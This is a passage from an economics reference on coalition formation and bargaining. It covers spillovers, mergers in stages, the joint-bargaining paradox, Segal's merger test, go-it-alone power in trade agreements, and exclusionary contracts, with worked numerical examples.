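The results so far assume that whoever rejects an offer makes the next one. Under that protocol, if every offer is accepted immediately, identical agents all have the same prospects if they reject. Montero shows that they may not when each new proposer is drawn at random. In one example with five identical agents, if three form a coalition, they produce 9 and the remaining two produce 8 as a pair. If the agents split into two pairs and a single agent, each of the three groups gets 4. If four form a coalition, they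 produce 9 and the fifth agent gets nothing. Every other structure produces nothing.

In one equilibrium of this game, every proposer forms a coalition of three that includes both A and B. When the agents are patient, A and B get about 2.5 each and the other three get about 4 each. A and B accept little because they expect to be in the less profitable coalition whoever proposes, and proposers choose them because they accept little. Without spillovers, agents that rarely receive offers tend to accept less, which attracts offers and evens out the payoffs. Here, an agent that nobody invites can expect 4 in the second coalition, so it has no reason to accept less. A and B are therefore exploited even though they belong to the first coalition and contribute as much as anyone else.

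### Removing the advantage of moving first

In Bloch's game, the order of moves decides which of the identical agents gets the best position. If the six firms drew lots for the order, each could expect (1/9 + 5/45)/6 = 1/27 before the draw. At that point they would all prefer the 1/24 from a joint cartel, but after the draw the winner would prefer its 1/9.

One response is to accept only outcomes that do not depend on the order of moves. Moldovanu and Winter (1995), in *Order independent equilibria*, studied strategies that remain an equilibrium, with the same payoffs, whoever moves first. They found that in games without spillovers, if the strategies are stationary and involve no randomising, these payoffs must lie in the core, the set of outcomes that no group could improve on by breaking away.

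With spillovers, a group's gain from breaking away depends on how the others respond. In *Sequential coalition formation and the core in the presence of externalities*, Kóczy (2009) pointed out anomalies in Bloch's game compared with classical solutions such as the core. He changed the game so that its order-independent equilibria match what he calls the recursive core. Under this standard, a group considering breaking away assumes that the remaining agents will reach an outcome that meets the same standard among themselves. If several outcomes would, the group assumes the one that is worst for itself.

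Three sellers who share 36 equally pass this test, since one that left would get 9 instead of 12. No outcome passes in the public-good case. The agents never have more than 36 in total, so at least one of them gets 12 or less, and that agent would get 16 by leaving, because the other two would still pair up. Which agent avoids contributing depends entirely on who can commit first, not on anything about the agents themselves.

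A second paper from the same year, *Stationary Consistent Equilibrium Coalition Structures Constitute the Recursive Core* (Kóczy, 2009), lets a proposer suggest several coalitions at once. For example, a proposer could invite four agents to form two pairs, and neither pair would form unless all four agreed. This matters when a coalition is worth joining only if another forms alongside it. An agent limited to proposing one coalition at a time could not guarantee the second one, so a profitable arrangement might never form. Kóczy compares such proposals to mergers in which the firms also agree to sell off part of the business.

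Bidding could also replace the fixed order. Agreements would still be irreversible, but the agents' bids would determine which proposal goes forward and who pays whom. In the public-good case, an agent that stays out gets 9 more than each of the others, so the right to stay out is worth paying for. But universal cooperation produces a total of 36 instead of 30, which leaves more money for bids that support it. Bidding games like this have an equilibrium that achieves the largest possible total, although they can also have wasteful equilibria. *Bidding with Coalitional Externalities* (Ju and Wettstein, 2025) also uses bidding to study games with spillovers.

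Competition for an agent does not guarantee it a good payoff, even without spillovers. In a procedure devised by Eric Maskin, agents arrive in a fixed order and the leaders of existing coalitions bid for each newcomer. Maskin concluded that everyone ends up in one coalition unless spillovers are positive, but his proof covered only three agents. De Clippel and Serrano found a counterexample with four agents and no spillovers. A and B can bid for C, and then for D. C joins B for nothing, although B and C produce 100 together and neither can produce anything alone. A does not bid for C because, if A won C, B would outbid A for D and A would end up with less than 1. If A lets B have C, A can hire D for 1 and keep 9. The four agents then produce 110 in total, when they could have produced 120.

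Most of these outcomes also depend on agreements being irreversible. In *Sequential Formation of Coalitions through Bilateral Agreements*, Porteiro, Pérez-Castrillo and Macho-Stadler studied the same type of cartel market but let firms combine step by step through two-party agreements. If the firms are patient and there are enough of them at the start, they all end up in a single cartel. This reverses Bloch's result, where larger numbers of firms lead some to stay out.

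Reopening an agreement can recover the lost value without making the division fairer. In the public-good case, the pair could invite the outsider back and share the missing 6 units. With fallbacks of 16 for the outsider and 14 for the pair combined, the Nash split gives the outsider 19 and the other two 8.5 each. All three gain, but the agent that walked out gains the most. Ray and Vohra point out that this agent has that bargaining power only if it actually leaves first. In their later survey, they add that renegotiation does not always lead to the largest total when there are spillovers.

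## Merging first and admitting the rest on worse terms

When agreements can be renegotiated, outsiders are less likely to stay out for good, because the members of an early coalition can gain by admitting them. But by then the members have an agreement to fall back on and outsiders do not.

### Who has to consent

Ray sets out two rules for renegotiable agreements. Nobody can change an agent's coalition without that agent's consent, and nobody can redivide a coalition's worth without the consent of every member whose payoff changes. Neither rule gives outsiders a say over a merger, so while C stands alone, A and B can merge without its consent, even if the merger lowers C's payoff.

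Without spillovers, this gap in the rules does no harm. A merger between A and B doesn't change C's payoff, so only deals that C accepts can change it. C can always refuse, so it never ends up with less than it would get alone. With negative spillovers, A and B can lower C's payoff by merging before they ask for its consent.

### Why the first two agents merge before inviting the third

Suppose any two of three agents can produce 1, all three can produce 1.3, and an agent alone produces nothing. If mergers are final, A and B form a pair and get 0.5 each, which is more than the 0.433 each would get from an equal split of 1.3. C gets nothing, and the agents lose the extra 0.3 that all three could have produced together.

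If the agreement is renegotiable, A and B can admit C and share the 0.3. How they share it depends on whether A and B still have separate votes. *Preferential trading arrangements as strategic positioning* (Seidmann, 2006) models three countries that must each approve the final deal. On average they split the surplus equally, so C gets 0.1. But if A and B have merged into a single agent, only two parties negotiate. *A Theory of Negotiations and Formation of Coalitions* (Gomes, 1999) proves that they then reach the Nash split, which gives C 0.15.

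| Type of agreement | A and B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Mergers are final | 0.5 each | 0 |
| Renegotiable, with three separate votes | 0.6 each | 0.10 |
| Renegotiable, with the pair bargaining as one | 0.575 each | 0.15 |
| Equal split | 0.433 each | 0.433 |

A and B do slightly worse as one agent because they collect one share of the surplus instead of two. Either way, C's terms fail the peer and joint-bargain tests but pass the starting-point test, because C had nothing before.

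A and B merge before admitting C, even though inviting C at the start would avoid a round of delay, because A keeps more this way. Suppose that the agents are patient, that they vote separately, and that whoever rejects an offer proposes next. If A invites both of the others, either one can reject, form a pair of its own, and end with 0.6 after admitting the third agent. A would have to offer each of them about 0.6, which would leave A with 0.1. If A invites only B, it has to give 0.6 only to B. A and B then approach C, which has nobody left to pair with and accepts 0.1, so A keeps 0.6.

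The first agreement therefore protects A and B from being undercut. Before they sign it, C can answer a poor offer by proposing a pair to one of them and leaving the other with nothing. Afterwards, any deal C proposes needs both their signatures, and each can insist on at least the 0.5 it already has. Ray and Vohra trace this idea to several papers, including a 2000 paper by Akira Okada. They conclude that agents generally have to merge in stages, because they need the first agreement's protection to negotiate the second safely.

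The example of an employer and two workers follows the same pattern. The employer hires only one worker when mergers are final, but hires both, one after the other, when mergers can be renegotiated. Ray reports that the first worker gets about as much as the employer and the second gets less, although the two workers are equally productive.

In some games, the agents can only merge in stages. *A Theory of Gradual Coalition Formation* (Seidmann and Winter, 1998) shows that in games without spillovers, agents who keep bargaining after they reach an agreement always end up in the grand coalition. But the grand coalition can't form in one step if the core is empty, meaning that some group could always do better by breaking away. The core is empty in the example above because satisfying all three possible pairs would take a total of 1.5, and the agents have only 1.3.

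Agents may merge in stages even when they could all have been satisfied at once. In the first table, one agent alone has 10, a pair has 50 and all three have 96. If mergers are final, patient agents all join at once and get 32 each. If agreements are renegotiable and the discount factor δ is above about 0.7, Seidmann's model predicts that a pair forms first. The late joiner then gets 22 if the pair's members vote separately, or 28 if they bargain as one, as in the first section. The right to renegotiate can therefore help or hurt the last agent. It raises C's payoff from 0 to at least 0.1 in the example where final mergers would have excluded C, and lowers it from 32 to 28 or less in this one, where they would have included C.

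### When merging makes the outsider's fallback worse

Now suppose that each agent has 4 alone. A merged pair has 12 and cuts the outsider to 1, perhaps by taking over a resource that all three had been using. All three together have 15, so bargaining at once would give each of them 5. If A and B merge first and then bargain with C as one agent, the payoffs change in two steps:

| Stage | A and B | C | Total |
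|---|---|---|---|
| All apart | 4 each | 4 | 12 |
| A and B have merged | 6 each | 1 | 13 |
| C has joined them | 6.5 each | 2 | 15 |

In the last step, the surplus is 15 − 12 − 1 = 2. The pair and C each get half, so the pair ends with 13 and C with 2. C joins willingly because its only alternative is 1, yet it has lost half of what it had before anyone merged. It fails all three tests. Keeping three separate votes would be worse for C, which would get 1.67 while A and B got 6.67 each.

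C's consent is real, but C gives it only after the merger of A and B has reduced its fallback from 4 to 1. C could refuse any deal that gave it less than 1, but it had no power to block the merger. In the example without spillovers, the right to refuse a deal was enough to protect C from any loss, because A and B could not change what C had alone.

Seidmann's model gives a general formula for three interchangeable agents with separate votes. Let v be the payoff of each member of the first pair before the third agent joins, let w be the outsider's payoff at that point, and let e be an equal share of the grand coalition's worth. On average, the final payoffs are

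e + (v − w)/3 for each member of the pair, and e − 2(v − w)/3 for the late joiner.

Here v is 6, w is 1 and e is 5, so each member of the pair gets 6.67 and the outsider gets 1.67. Patient agents form a pair first if v is greater than w. If v is smaller than w, as in the cartel market and the public-good case, an early pair would strengthen the outsider, so all three join at once. Early exit was profitable in those two cases because an agent could commit to staying out, which no agent can do in Seidmann's model.

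Because the condition compares the members with the outsider rather than with their own starting point, two agents may merge at a loss if the outsider loses more. Suppose the merged pair has only 7 instead of 12, so that A and B drop from 4 to 3.5 each while C still drops to 1. The surplus from admitting C is now 15 − 7 − 1 = 7, and with separate votes each agent gets a third of it. A and B end with 5.83 each and C with 3.33. A and B accept a temporary loss of 0.5 each because they end up with 0.83 more than the 5 each would get by bargaining with C at the start.

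Gomes points out that a pair can demand compensation from an outsider it can harm, even when the three agents produce no more together than they did apart. Gomes (2020) later found, in *Valuations and dynamics of negotiations*, that an agent's expected payoff rises with the harm it can impose on others. The rivalry column in the first section is an example, since the agents there differ only in that A and B can push C from 10 down to 4 by merging. If patient agents take turns at random to propose, and merged pairs bargain as one, Gomes's 1999 model gives A and B an expected payoff of 33 each and C 30. Without the spillover, each would expect 32. C loses 2 on average even though A and B may not pair up, because the possibility that they will lets either of them offer C less to merge.

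### The race to be in the pair

In the example with worths of 4, 12 and 15, any of the three agents could have been the late joiner. A and C could have merged first, or B and C, and the agent left out would have ended with 2. Each agent therefore has a reason to move before the others do. If A expects the other two to wait, it can get 6.5 by pairing with one of them, compared with 5 from a joint bargain. If A expects B and C to pair, it will get 2 unless it can break up their deal. A would gain by offering B any amount between the 6.5 that C is offering and 11, above which A would do better as the late joiner.

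C would make the same kind of counteroffer if it were about to be left out, so how the first pair divides its 13 depends on the protocol. If whoever rejects an offer proposes next, patient partners get 6.5 each. If each proposer is drawn at random, the partner accepts 5, its expected payoff from a new draw, while the proposer keeps 8 and the late joiner still gets 2. The partner would also get 5 in a joint bargain, so the proposer gains everything the late joiner loses.

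Before the draw, each agent can expect 5 from the random protocol, the same as from bargaining at once. Together, the agents lose only 2 from the race, in the round when they have 13 instead of 15. But they could lose much more if they have to use resources to move faster. If the pair divides its share equally, each member gets 4.5 more than the late joiner, so an agent might use up to 4.5 to secure a place. Any resources used this way come out of the 15, and one agent will still end up with 2.

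All three agents would be better off avoiding such spending, but a promise not to pair off is useful only if it binds all of them. That agreement is itself a three-way deal, and each agent can hold out for 6.5 before signing it. If all three did so, their demands would total 19.5, more than the 15 available.

### Go-it-alone power among states

The political scientist Lloyd Gruber described the same effect in international politics in *Ruling the World* (2000) and called it go-it-alone power. Some states can benefit from a new institution without the participation of others, and setting it up removes the status quo that the others preferred. The others then join even though they would rather the institution had never existed, so their joining shows only that they prefer membership to being left out.

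One of Gruber's cases is Mexico's entry into the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). The United States and Canada signed a free trade agreement in 1988. Mexico sought a similar agreement in 1990, and NAFTA took effect in 1994. In Gruber's account, the earlier agreement threatened to divert trade and investment from Mexico to Canada. Mexico's government could no longer choose the pre-1988 situation, so it had to choose between joining and being the only one of the three countries left out.

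The main criticism is that this account depends on what Mexico would have preferred if the other two had never signed, which nobody can observe. Mexico had been lowering its trade barriers since the mid-1980s, and its government hoped a treaty would attract foreign investors and make the reforms harder to reverse, so it might have wanted an agreement with the United States anyway. If so, Mexico would still pass the starting-point test, though it may have received less than an equal share of the gains.

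Seidmann suggests that Mexico can also be seen as an early mover in the same event. The economist Arvind Panagariya had argued that Mexico lost tariff revenue by joining NAFTA. Seidmann replies that the agreement may have hurt other Latin American countries even more, which would have strengthened Mexico's position in its later trade talks with them. A country can therefore be a late joiner in one negotiation and part of the early coalition in the next.

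The type of trade agreement also affects how much of their advantage early members keep. Members of a customs union set a common tariff, so they have to admit a newcomer together. In a free trade area, each member can sign its own agreement with the outsider. If the country with two agreements earns more than the countries with one, the original members compete to sign up the outsider and lose some of their advantage. With a gap of 5 between v and w, as in the example above, patient members of a customs union would end with 6.67 each, while members of a free trade area would average 6.25. The late joiner would get 2.5 instead of 1.67. Seidmann concludes that patient countries choose the customs union, unless a free trade area would give its members a larger initial lead over the outsider.

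Seidmann uses the same reasoning to explain why countries rarely let others join a trade agreement without permission. If two countries profit from forming a pair first, the profit comes from controlling the terms on which others join. Otherwise, they do better to negotiate a joint agreement from the start.

One country's commitment not to make bilateral deals can make joint talks more attractive. The United States avoided bilateral trade deals for decades and negotiated through the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a treaty with many members. In 1982, it announced that it would pursue both kinds of agreement. Some economists have argued that the earlier policy kept the joint talks going, but it wasn't clear why one country's restraint should stop the others from pairing off. Seidmann argues that a joint deal normally has to compensate all three countries for giving up the chance to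 pair, but only two if the third has ruled out pairing. In the example above, two claims of 6.5 come to 13, which the 15 can cover, leaving at most 2 for the country that made the commitment.

### When renegotiation reaches the largest total

Without spillovers, renegotiation eventually leads to an efficient outcome, meaning no other outcome would be better for everyone. Okada's paper and *A Theory of Gradual Coalition Formation* showed this for agents with stationary strategies, in games where combining groups never lowers their total worth. *Coalition Formation with Binding Agreements* (Hyndman and Ray, 2007) showed it without either restriction. The result is notable because, when agreements are irreversible, agents who remember the past can sustain almost any outcome, including very wasteful ones.

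Ray and Vohra give an example in which agents can still stop before producing all they could. Four agents can produce 3 units together. A and B can produce 1 as a pair, as can C and D, and no other group can produce anything. In one equilibrium, the two pairs form and then stop, leaving 1 unit unproduced. The agents reject every proposal to join all four, because whoever rejects it expects to claim the whole extra unit. But an agent risks nothing by making such a proposal, since its existing agreement remains in force. Hyndman and Ray's result assumes that agents like to see others gain when they lose nothing themselves. Such an agent would make the proposal even if it expected someone else to collect the extra unit, which is enough to break the deadlock.

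Agents can lose value through delay even if they eventually reach an efficient outcome. They lose 0.3 for one round in the first example of this section, and 2 for one round in the second. Gomes (2005), in *Multilateral contracting with externalities*, found that in games with spillovers, if the grand coalition produces the largest total, the agents reach it in a finite number of rounds, and the loss from delay disappears as they become more patient.

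That condition matters because the grand coalition gives everyone a veto over what happens next. Without it, agents can get stuck in a bad arrangement. In an example from Ray and Vohra, three agents cannot all work together. If they stay apart, they get 6 each. If A pairs with B or C, the partners get 5 each and the third agent gets nothing. If B and C pair up, they get 10 each and A gets nothing. Suppose that A and B are already partners. All three agents would be better off apart, but A refuses to release B because B and C would then pair up and leave A with nothing. The total payoff therefore stays at 10, although it would be 18 with all three apart or 20 with B and C together.

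B and C could solve the problem by paying A enough to let B go, if they can afford a large upfront payment. But such payments can also encourage agents to form bad partnerships so they can demand money to end them. Hyndman and Ray show that with three agents, under mild conditions, at least one starting point leads to an efficient outcome. In some games with four agents, no starting point does.

Commitments that agents cannot undo can also lead to inefficient outcomes. In *Contracting with externalities and outside options*, Bloch and Gomes model agents who form coalitions step by step and can also make permanent decisions on their own. Apart from coordination failures, the outcome is efficient if what an agent can get by leaving the talks does not depend on what the others do. Otherwise, every equilibrium may be inefficient.

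The conditions for efficiency do not determine how the agents divide the total. In the example where a merger cuts the outsider's payoff from 4 to 1, renegotiation leads to the grand coalition because it produces the most. Payoffs of 5, 5 and 5 are efficient, but so are 6.5, 6.5 and 2. Once C has joined for 2, no surplus is left, so any change that gave C more would give A or B less, and either could veto it.

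## When merging early weakens those who merge

In the previous section, A and B did better by merging before they dealt with C. Merging first can also leave them worse off, even without spillovers. Suppose three agents can produce 1 if they all agree, and no smaller group can produce anything. If they bargain separately, they are in identical positions and get 1/3 each. If A and B merge first, the merged pair and C can't produce anything without each other, so they split the total equally. C gets 1/2, while A and B get 1/4 each.

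The economist John Harsanyi pointed out in 1977 that merging can weaken those who merge, which game theorists call the joint-bargaining paradox. Here the early movers fail the peer and joint-bargain tests, and the late joiner benefits.

The effect can be much larger with more agents. *The Shapley Group Value* (Flores, Molina and Tejada, 2014) shows that if all n agents must agree, a merged group of c agents gets 1/(n − c + 1) in total, whereas its members would get c/n in total if they stayed separate. The merged group gets less whenever it has at least two members and leaves at least one agent out. If nine agents out of ten merge, they get 1/18 each instead of 1/10, and the tenth agent gets 1/2.

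Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2007), in *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure*, proved that five solutions for bargaining between groups give the same answer when everyone must agree. The total is split equally among the parties, and each group's share is then split equally among its members. But all five solutions treat a group as a single party, so the fact that they give the same answer doesn't settle whether a group should count as one.

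Agents who foresee the loss will not merge unless merging gains them something else. If merging A and B raised the total from 1 to 1 + g, the pair would get (1 + g)/2, so g would have to exceed 1/3 for the pair to get more than the 2/3 it started with. Otherwise, each agent would rather wait for the other two to merge than race to be in the first pair.

### The right to talk

Chae and Heidhues's *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox* develops a bargaining solution in which forming a coalition never benefits its members when everyone must agree. In their explanation, each separate agent has a "right to talk", and merging reduces several of these rights to one, which improves the outsider's position.

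*The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2005) formalizes the right to talk as the chance to make a proposal. Each group first agrees on a proposal internally, and then one group's proposal is chosen at random. If the other side rejects it, bargaining continues with probability ρ. With probability 1 − ρ, the proposing group drops out, and if a deal requires everyone's agreement, all the agents get nothing.

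Let y be the amount C expects at the start of a round, and p the chance that the draw picks C's proposal. If C proposes, the pair accepts ρ(1 − y), and C keeps the rest. If the pair proposes, C accepts ρy. Therefore

y = p[1 − ρ(1 − y)] + (1 − p)ρy, which simplifies to y = p.

C's share equals its chance of proposing. If each group has the same chance, C gets 1/2, as in the paradox. Vidal-Puga instead makes a group's chance proportional to its size. C then proposes one time in three and gets 1/3, the same as if A and B had never merged, so the paradox disappears.

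As an odd side effect, this remedy lets an agent gain by recruiting a partner that contributes nothing. Suppose that only A and C have to agree, and B contributes nothing. A and C would normally get 1/2 each. If A brings B into its coalition and B has a chance to propose, Vidal-Puga's model gives A 7/12, B 1/12 and C 1/3. Vidal-Puga defends the result by comparing A to a negotiator who has to check with a spouse, since the other side must then convince two people.

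A group's influence could also fall somewhere between one voice per group and one per member. Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, derived a family of solutions in which a group's bargaining power is proportional to its size raised to some power α. Against C, the merged pair would get 2^α/(2^α + 1) of the total. This is 1/2 when α is 0 and 2/3 when α is 1, so merging increases the pair's share only if α is above 1. Sethi and Yoo, in *Group bargaining*, found that a group's total share rises with the proportion of members who must approve a deal and does not depend on the group's size.

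Whether A and B can still bargain separately depends on the kind of agreement they make. In *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem*, Imai reports an earlier result, obtained with the economist Naoki Watanabe, that forming a coalition leaves the division unchanged if members agree to share their payoffs but can still bargain individually. A full merger rules this out because it replaces the separate bargainers with one.

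Imai's example shows that a sharing contract can even strengthen a coalition. C values every unit of money equally, while A and B value each extra unit less as they get more, which makes them settle for less. When all three bargain separately, C gets 1/2 and A and B get 1/4 each. If one representative bargains for A and B, the pair gets only 1/3 in total. But if A and B keep bargaining individually, they can sign a contract that makes B's pay rise with the square of the coalition's income. B then values each unit the coalition earns equally and bargains as hard as C does. C can't reach a deal without B, so the pair gets 2/3.

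### An owner and two users

Merging can have the opposite effect if C has been able to play A and B against each other. Suppose C owns a resource that either A or B can use to produce a worth of 1, and a second user adds nothing. This has the same structure as Shapley's example of one left glove and two right gloves, so C's Shapley value is 2/3 and A and B get 1/6 each. If A and B merge, C has no alternative partner, and the two parties split the total equally. C then gets 1/2, and A and B get 1/4 each.

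After the merger, the payoffs in the owner's case are the same as in the joint-bargaining paradox, but what A and B could have expected separately is different. In the paradox, everyone must agree, so each of them can block a deal, and merging turns two vetoes into one. In the owner's case, neither user can block a deal alone, but the merged pair can.

Horn and Wolinsky (1988), in *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation*, found the same pattern in a model of a firm and two groups of workers. The groups form a joint union if they are substitutes in production and separate unions if they are complements. Chae and Heidhues (2003), in *Buyers' Alliances for Bargaining Power*, explain that each separate group bargains as though the other had already reached a deal, so the group and the firm split only the extra output that group adds.

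For example, suppose that the firm can produce s with one group and 1 with both. Each separate group adds 1 − s and gets half of that, so the two together get 1 − s. A joint union bargains over the whole output and gets 1/2. The Shapley value gives the separate groups (2 − s)/3 together, which is less extreme but leads to the same choice:

| Output with one group | Both groups' total, each bargaining over its added output | Both groups' total by Shapley value | Total for a joint union |
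|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

When only one group takes part, an output of 0 gives the joint-bargaining paradox and an output of 1 gives the case of the owner and two users. By either method, the groups gain from merging when one can produce more than half the output without the other. In *Decentralized or Collective Bargaining in a Strategy Experiment*, Berninghaus, Güth and Keser gave people in a laboratory a similar choice between joint and separate bargaining.

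### Segal's test

Segal (2003), in *Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining*, gives a general test for games without spillovers in which agents expect their Shapley values. Merging two agents pays if the presence of others reduces how much the two complement each other. To measure this, take any group S of the other agents and calculate

D(S) = v(S with A and B) − v(S with A) − v(S with B) + v(S),

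where v is worth. If D(S) is positive, A and B are complements in that group, because each adds more when the other is there. If it is negative, they are substitutes. In the notation of Flores and colleagues, A and B gain by merging if, for every outsider k and every group S of the remaining outsiders,

D(S with k) − D(S) ≤ 0,

with at least one difference below zero. They lose if the differences run the other way. If some are positive and others negative, the test gives no answer.

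With three agents, C is the only outsider, so D needs to be calculated only twice, once without C and once with it. The merger changes C's Shapley value by exactly one sixth of the difference between these two values of D.

When everyone must agree, A and B produce nothing without C, whether alone or together, so D is 0. With C, they produce 1 together but nothing separately, so D is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. C's presence raises D by 1, so the merger moves 1/6 from the pair to C.

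When C is the owner, D is again 0 without C. With C, D is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because either user makes the other unnecessary. Adding C therefore lowers D by 1, and the merger moves 1/6 from the owner to the users.

In the majority game, any two agents can produce 1. D is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 without C, so A and B are complements, but it drops to 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 with C. Because of this fall of 2, C loses 1/3, which is all it could have expected.

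| Who merges, and who is left | D without C | D with C | C's payoff if nobody merges | C's payoff if A and B merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any two, when all must agree | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Both users; C is the owner | 0 | −1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Owner and one user; C is the other user | 1 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Any two in the majority game | 1 | −1 | 1/3 | 0 |

The test also explains the result for the first table in this reference, where one agent alone has 10, two together have 50 and all three together have 96. There D is 50 − 10 − 10 = 30 without C and 96 − 50 − 50 + 10 = 6 with it. This fall of 24 reduces C's payoff by 4 units, from 32 to 28.

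In a three-agent game, the first pair to merge gains or loses the same amount whichever two agents are in it. If the pair would gain, the agents race to be in it. If it would lose, each agent would prefer to be the outsider.

In a working paper with the same title, Segal (2000) splits the effect of a merger into two parts. Suppose A takes control of B's resources. Exclusion lets A stop C from using them without A, and inclusion lets A use them without B's separate agreement. In the majority game, each part gains the pair 1/6, for a total of 1/3. When the two users merge, exclusion accounts for the whole gain of 1/6, because the owner can no longer turn to B alone. When everyone must agree, exclusion gains nothing, since C could never have used B's resources without A. Inclusion then loses the pair 1/6, because it removes B's veto.

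A small change in what A and B can produce together without C may reverse whether merging benefits them. Vidal-Puga takes an example from a 2003 paper by the economists Krasa, Temimi and Yannelis, in which A and B can each produce 1 alone. Together they can produce 2.5 if they are fully informed, but only 2 if each has private information. D with C present is 0.125 in both cases. With full information, D without C is 0.5, and A and B each gain 1/32 by merging. With private information, D without C is 0, and they each lose 1/96. If they merge but keep their separate chances to propose, they each gain 1/32 in both cases.

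Segal's test leaves out attitudes to risk. For two buyers who deal with different suppliers in unrelated markets, the differences are all zero, so merging should have no effect. Chae and Heidhues show that merging can still help buyers who dislike risk. Each buyer bears only half the loss if one negotiation fails, and the alliance can count on income from the other, so it can bargain harder.

### Which late joiners gain

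An agent is indispensable if the others can produce nothing without it. C is indispensable both when everyone must agree and when it owns the resource, but it gains from joining last only when everyone must agree. An indispensable agent gains from joining last if the early members also need each other, and loses if it needed only one of them. The resource owner therefore loses when the users merge first, though it still gets half of the total.

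A replaceable late joiner is in a much weaker position. If the merged pair gains nothing by working with C, C gets only what it would get alone. It loses whatever it could have earned by being useful to A or B separately. This happens to the second user and to the outsider in the majority game.

Most cases lie in between. Suppose three interchangeable agents can produce 1 together, any two can produce q, and one alone can produce nothing. If A and B merge, their fallback is q, so C gets (1 − q)/2. If they instead keep separate chances to propose, C gets (1 − q)/3 under Vidal-Puga's formula.

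| Worth of any pair (q) | C if nobody merges | C if A and B bargain as one | C if A and B keep separate chances to propose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

If A and B merge fully, C gains only if a pair can produce less than a third of what all three can. If A and B merge but keep their separate chances to propose, C never gains, and it loses whenever a pair can produce anything.

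### How an indispensable outsider becomes replaceable

A merged pair's share rises if the agent it needs gains a rival. If A and B have merged and need C, C gets 1/2. If D can now supply the same thing, the pair needs only one of them. Its Shapley value rises to 2/3, and C and D get 1/6 each. C and D can raise their shares to 1/4 each by merging with each other. With ten separate suppliers, each would get 1/110.

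Changing how much consent a decision requires has a similar effect. *The Paradox of New Members* (Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton, 2007) analyses a committee that divides 120 points. One strong member has three votes and two weak members have two each. A proposal needs five votes, so it can pass only with the support of the strong member and at least one weak member. If proposers are drawn at random for up to 20 rounds, the strong member can expect 118 points, because each weak member accepts very little for fear of being left out.

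If the committee admits a fourth member with one vote, the two weak members and the newcomer have the five votes they need without the strong member. The strong member's expected payoff falls to 44.75, although its votes have not changed. If the committee keeps its three members and lowers the requirement to four votes, any two members can pass a proposal, and each member has an expected payoff of 40.

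The early coalition may also find its own substitute for what the outsider supplies. Suppose that A and B have merged in the case where everyone must agree, and then develop a way to produce r without C. Their fallback rises from 0 to r, and C's payoff falls from 1/2 to (1 − r)/2. If r exceeds 1/3, C gets less than the 1/3 it would have received by bargaining before A and B merged. If r is 0.6, for example, C gets 0.2. An indispensable agent that delays joining to get better terms therefore risks getting worse ones if the others can replace it in the meantime.

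## Separate offers, exclusion and ransom

An indispensable agent loses bargaining power once others can replace it. An organiser can weaken several agents this way if it needs only some of them and approaches them one at a time. The organiser may be a single agent or an early coalition that acts as one.

Suppose an organiser wants to take over a resource that A, B and C all use, and needs the signatures of any two of them. If it succeeds, it gains 20 and each of the three agents loses 9, including any that didn't sign. The agents would lose 27 in total, so the takeover is wasteful, and the organiser couldn't afford to compensate all three. It makes a single final offer to A, then to B, then to C, and everyone sees the replies. The result follows from working backwards:

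1. If exactly one of A and B has signed, C decides the outcome. C signs for just over 9, which the organiser will pay to gain 20.
2. If A has signed and B refuses, the organiser will buy C's signature and B will lose 9 anyway. B therefore signs for almost nothing.
3. If A has refused, the organiser needs both B and C. They want 9 each, and the organiser will pay because 18 is less than 20.
4. A can therefore expect to lose 9 even if it refuses, so A signs for almost nothing, and B does the same.

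The organiser keeps nearly all of the 20 and never has to approach C. Each agent ends up 9 worse off than it started. The threat works only because the organiser could afford to pay 18.

If the organiser gains only 15, it can't afford to pay B and C 9 each, so it gives up if A refuses. A can therefore insist on 9. Once A has signed, B is in the same position as before, because the organiser would still pay C 9 if B refused. B therefore signs for almost nothing. A breaks even, B and C lose 9 each, and the organiser keeps 6. If the organiser gains less than 9, it can't afford even one decisive signature and the takeover fails.

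### Exclusionary contracts

Economists developed this argument to explain contracts in which customers promise not to buy from a seller's rivals. Critics associated with the University of Chicago had argued that a monopolist could not profit by using such contracts to keep a rival out. They reasoned that a monopoly price costs each customer more than it earns the seller, because customers also give up some purchases, so the seller can't afford to pay them enough to sign.

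In *Naked Exclusion*, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991) replied that this assumes one free customer is enough to attract a rival. If a rival needs 15 out of 100 customers to cover its costs, the monopolist can keep it out by signing up 86. When all the customers answer at once, they may all refuse because each expects the others to refuse. They may also all sign without being paid if each expects the others to sign, because refusing would then gain them nothing.

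The monopolist can also succeed without such pessimism if it divides and conquers, paying some customers and leaving the rest to bear the loss. *Exclusive Contracts with Cournot Competition* (2020) credits Segal and the economist Michael Whinston with showing this in 2000. In the takeover example, the organiser could offer A and B just over 9 each at the same time and offer C nothing. It would keep nearly 2 if it gains 20, but lose money if it gains only 15. Approaching the agents in turn costs it at most 9 in either case.

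Rasmusen and colleagues give a larger example. A seller needs 90 of 100 customers to sign. It earns 10 from each customer if the rival stays out, and each customer loses 14. Buying 90 signatures would cost 1,260, more than the 1,000 it would earn. But if it paid the first 70 customers 14 each, or 980 in total, it would then spend 280 on the last 20 signatures to secure 300 from the remaining 30 customers. Those 30 know this, so they sign for nothing, and the seller could exclude the rival for 980. The first 70 also sign for nothing, because the seller can do without ten customers and no single refusal would stop it.

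Segal and Whinston corrected the general condition for sequential offers. In their reply, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) welcomed the improvement and stressed that exclusionary contracts are profitable only under limited conditions. Chiara Fumagalli and Massimo Motta identified one limit, which applies when the customers are firms that compete fiercely with one another. No firm signs, because each expects that a firm that stays free can buy from the rival, undercut the firms that signed, and grow large enough to support the rival alone.

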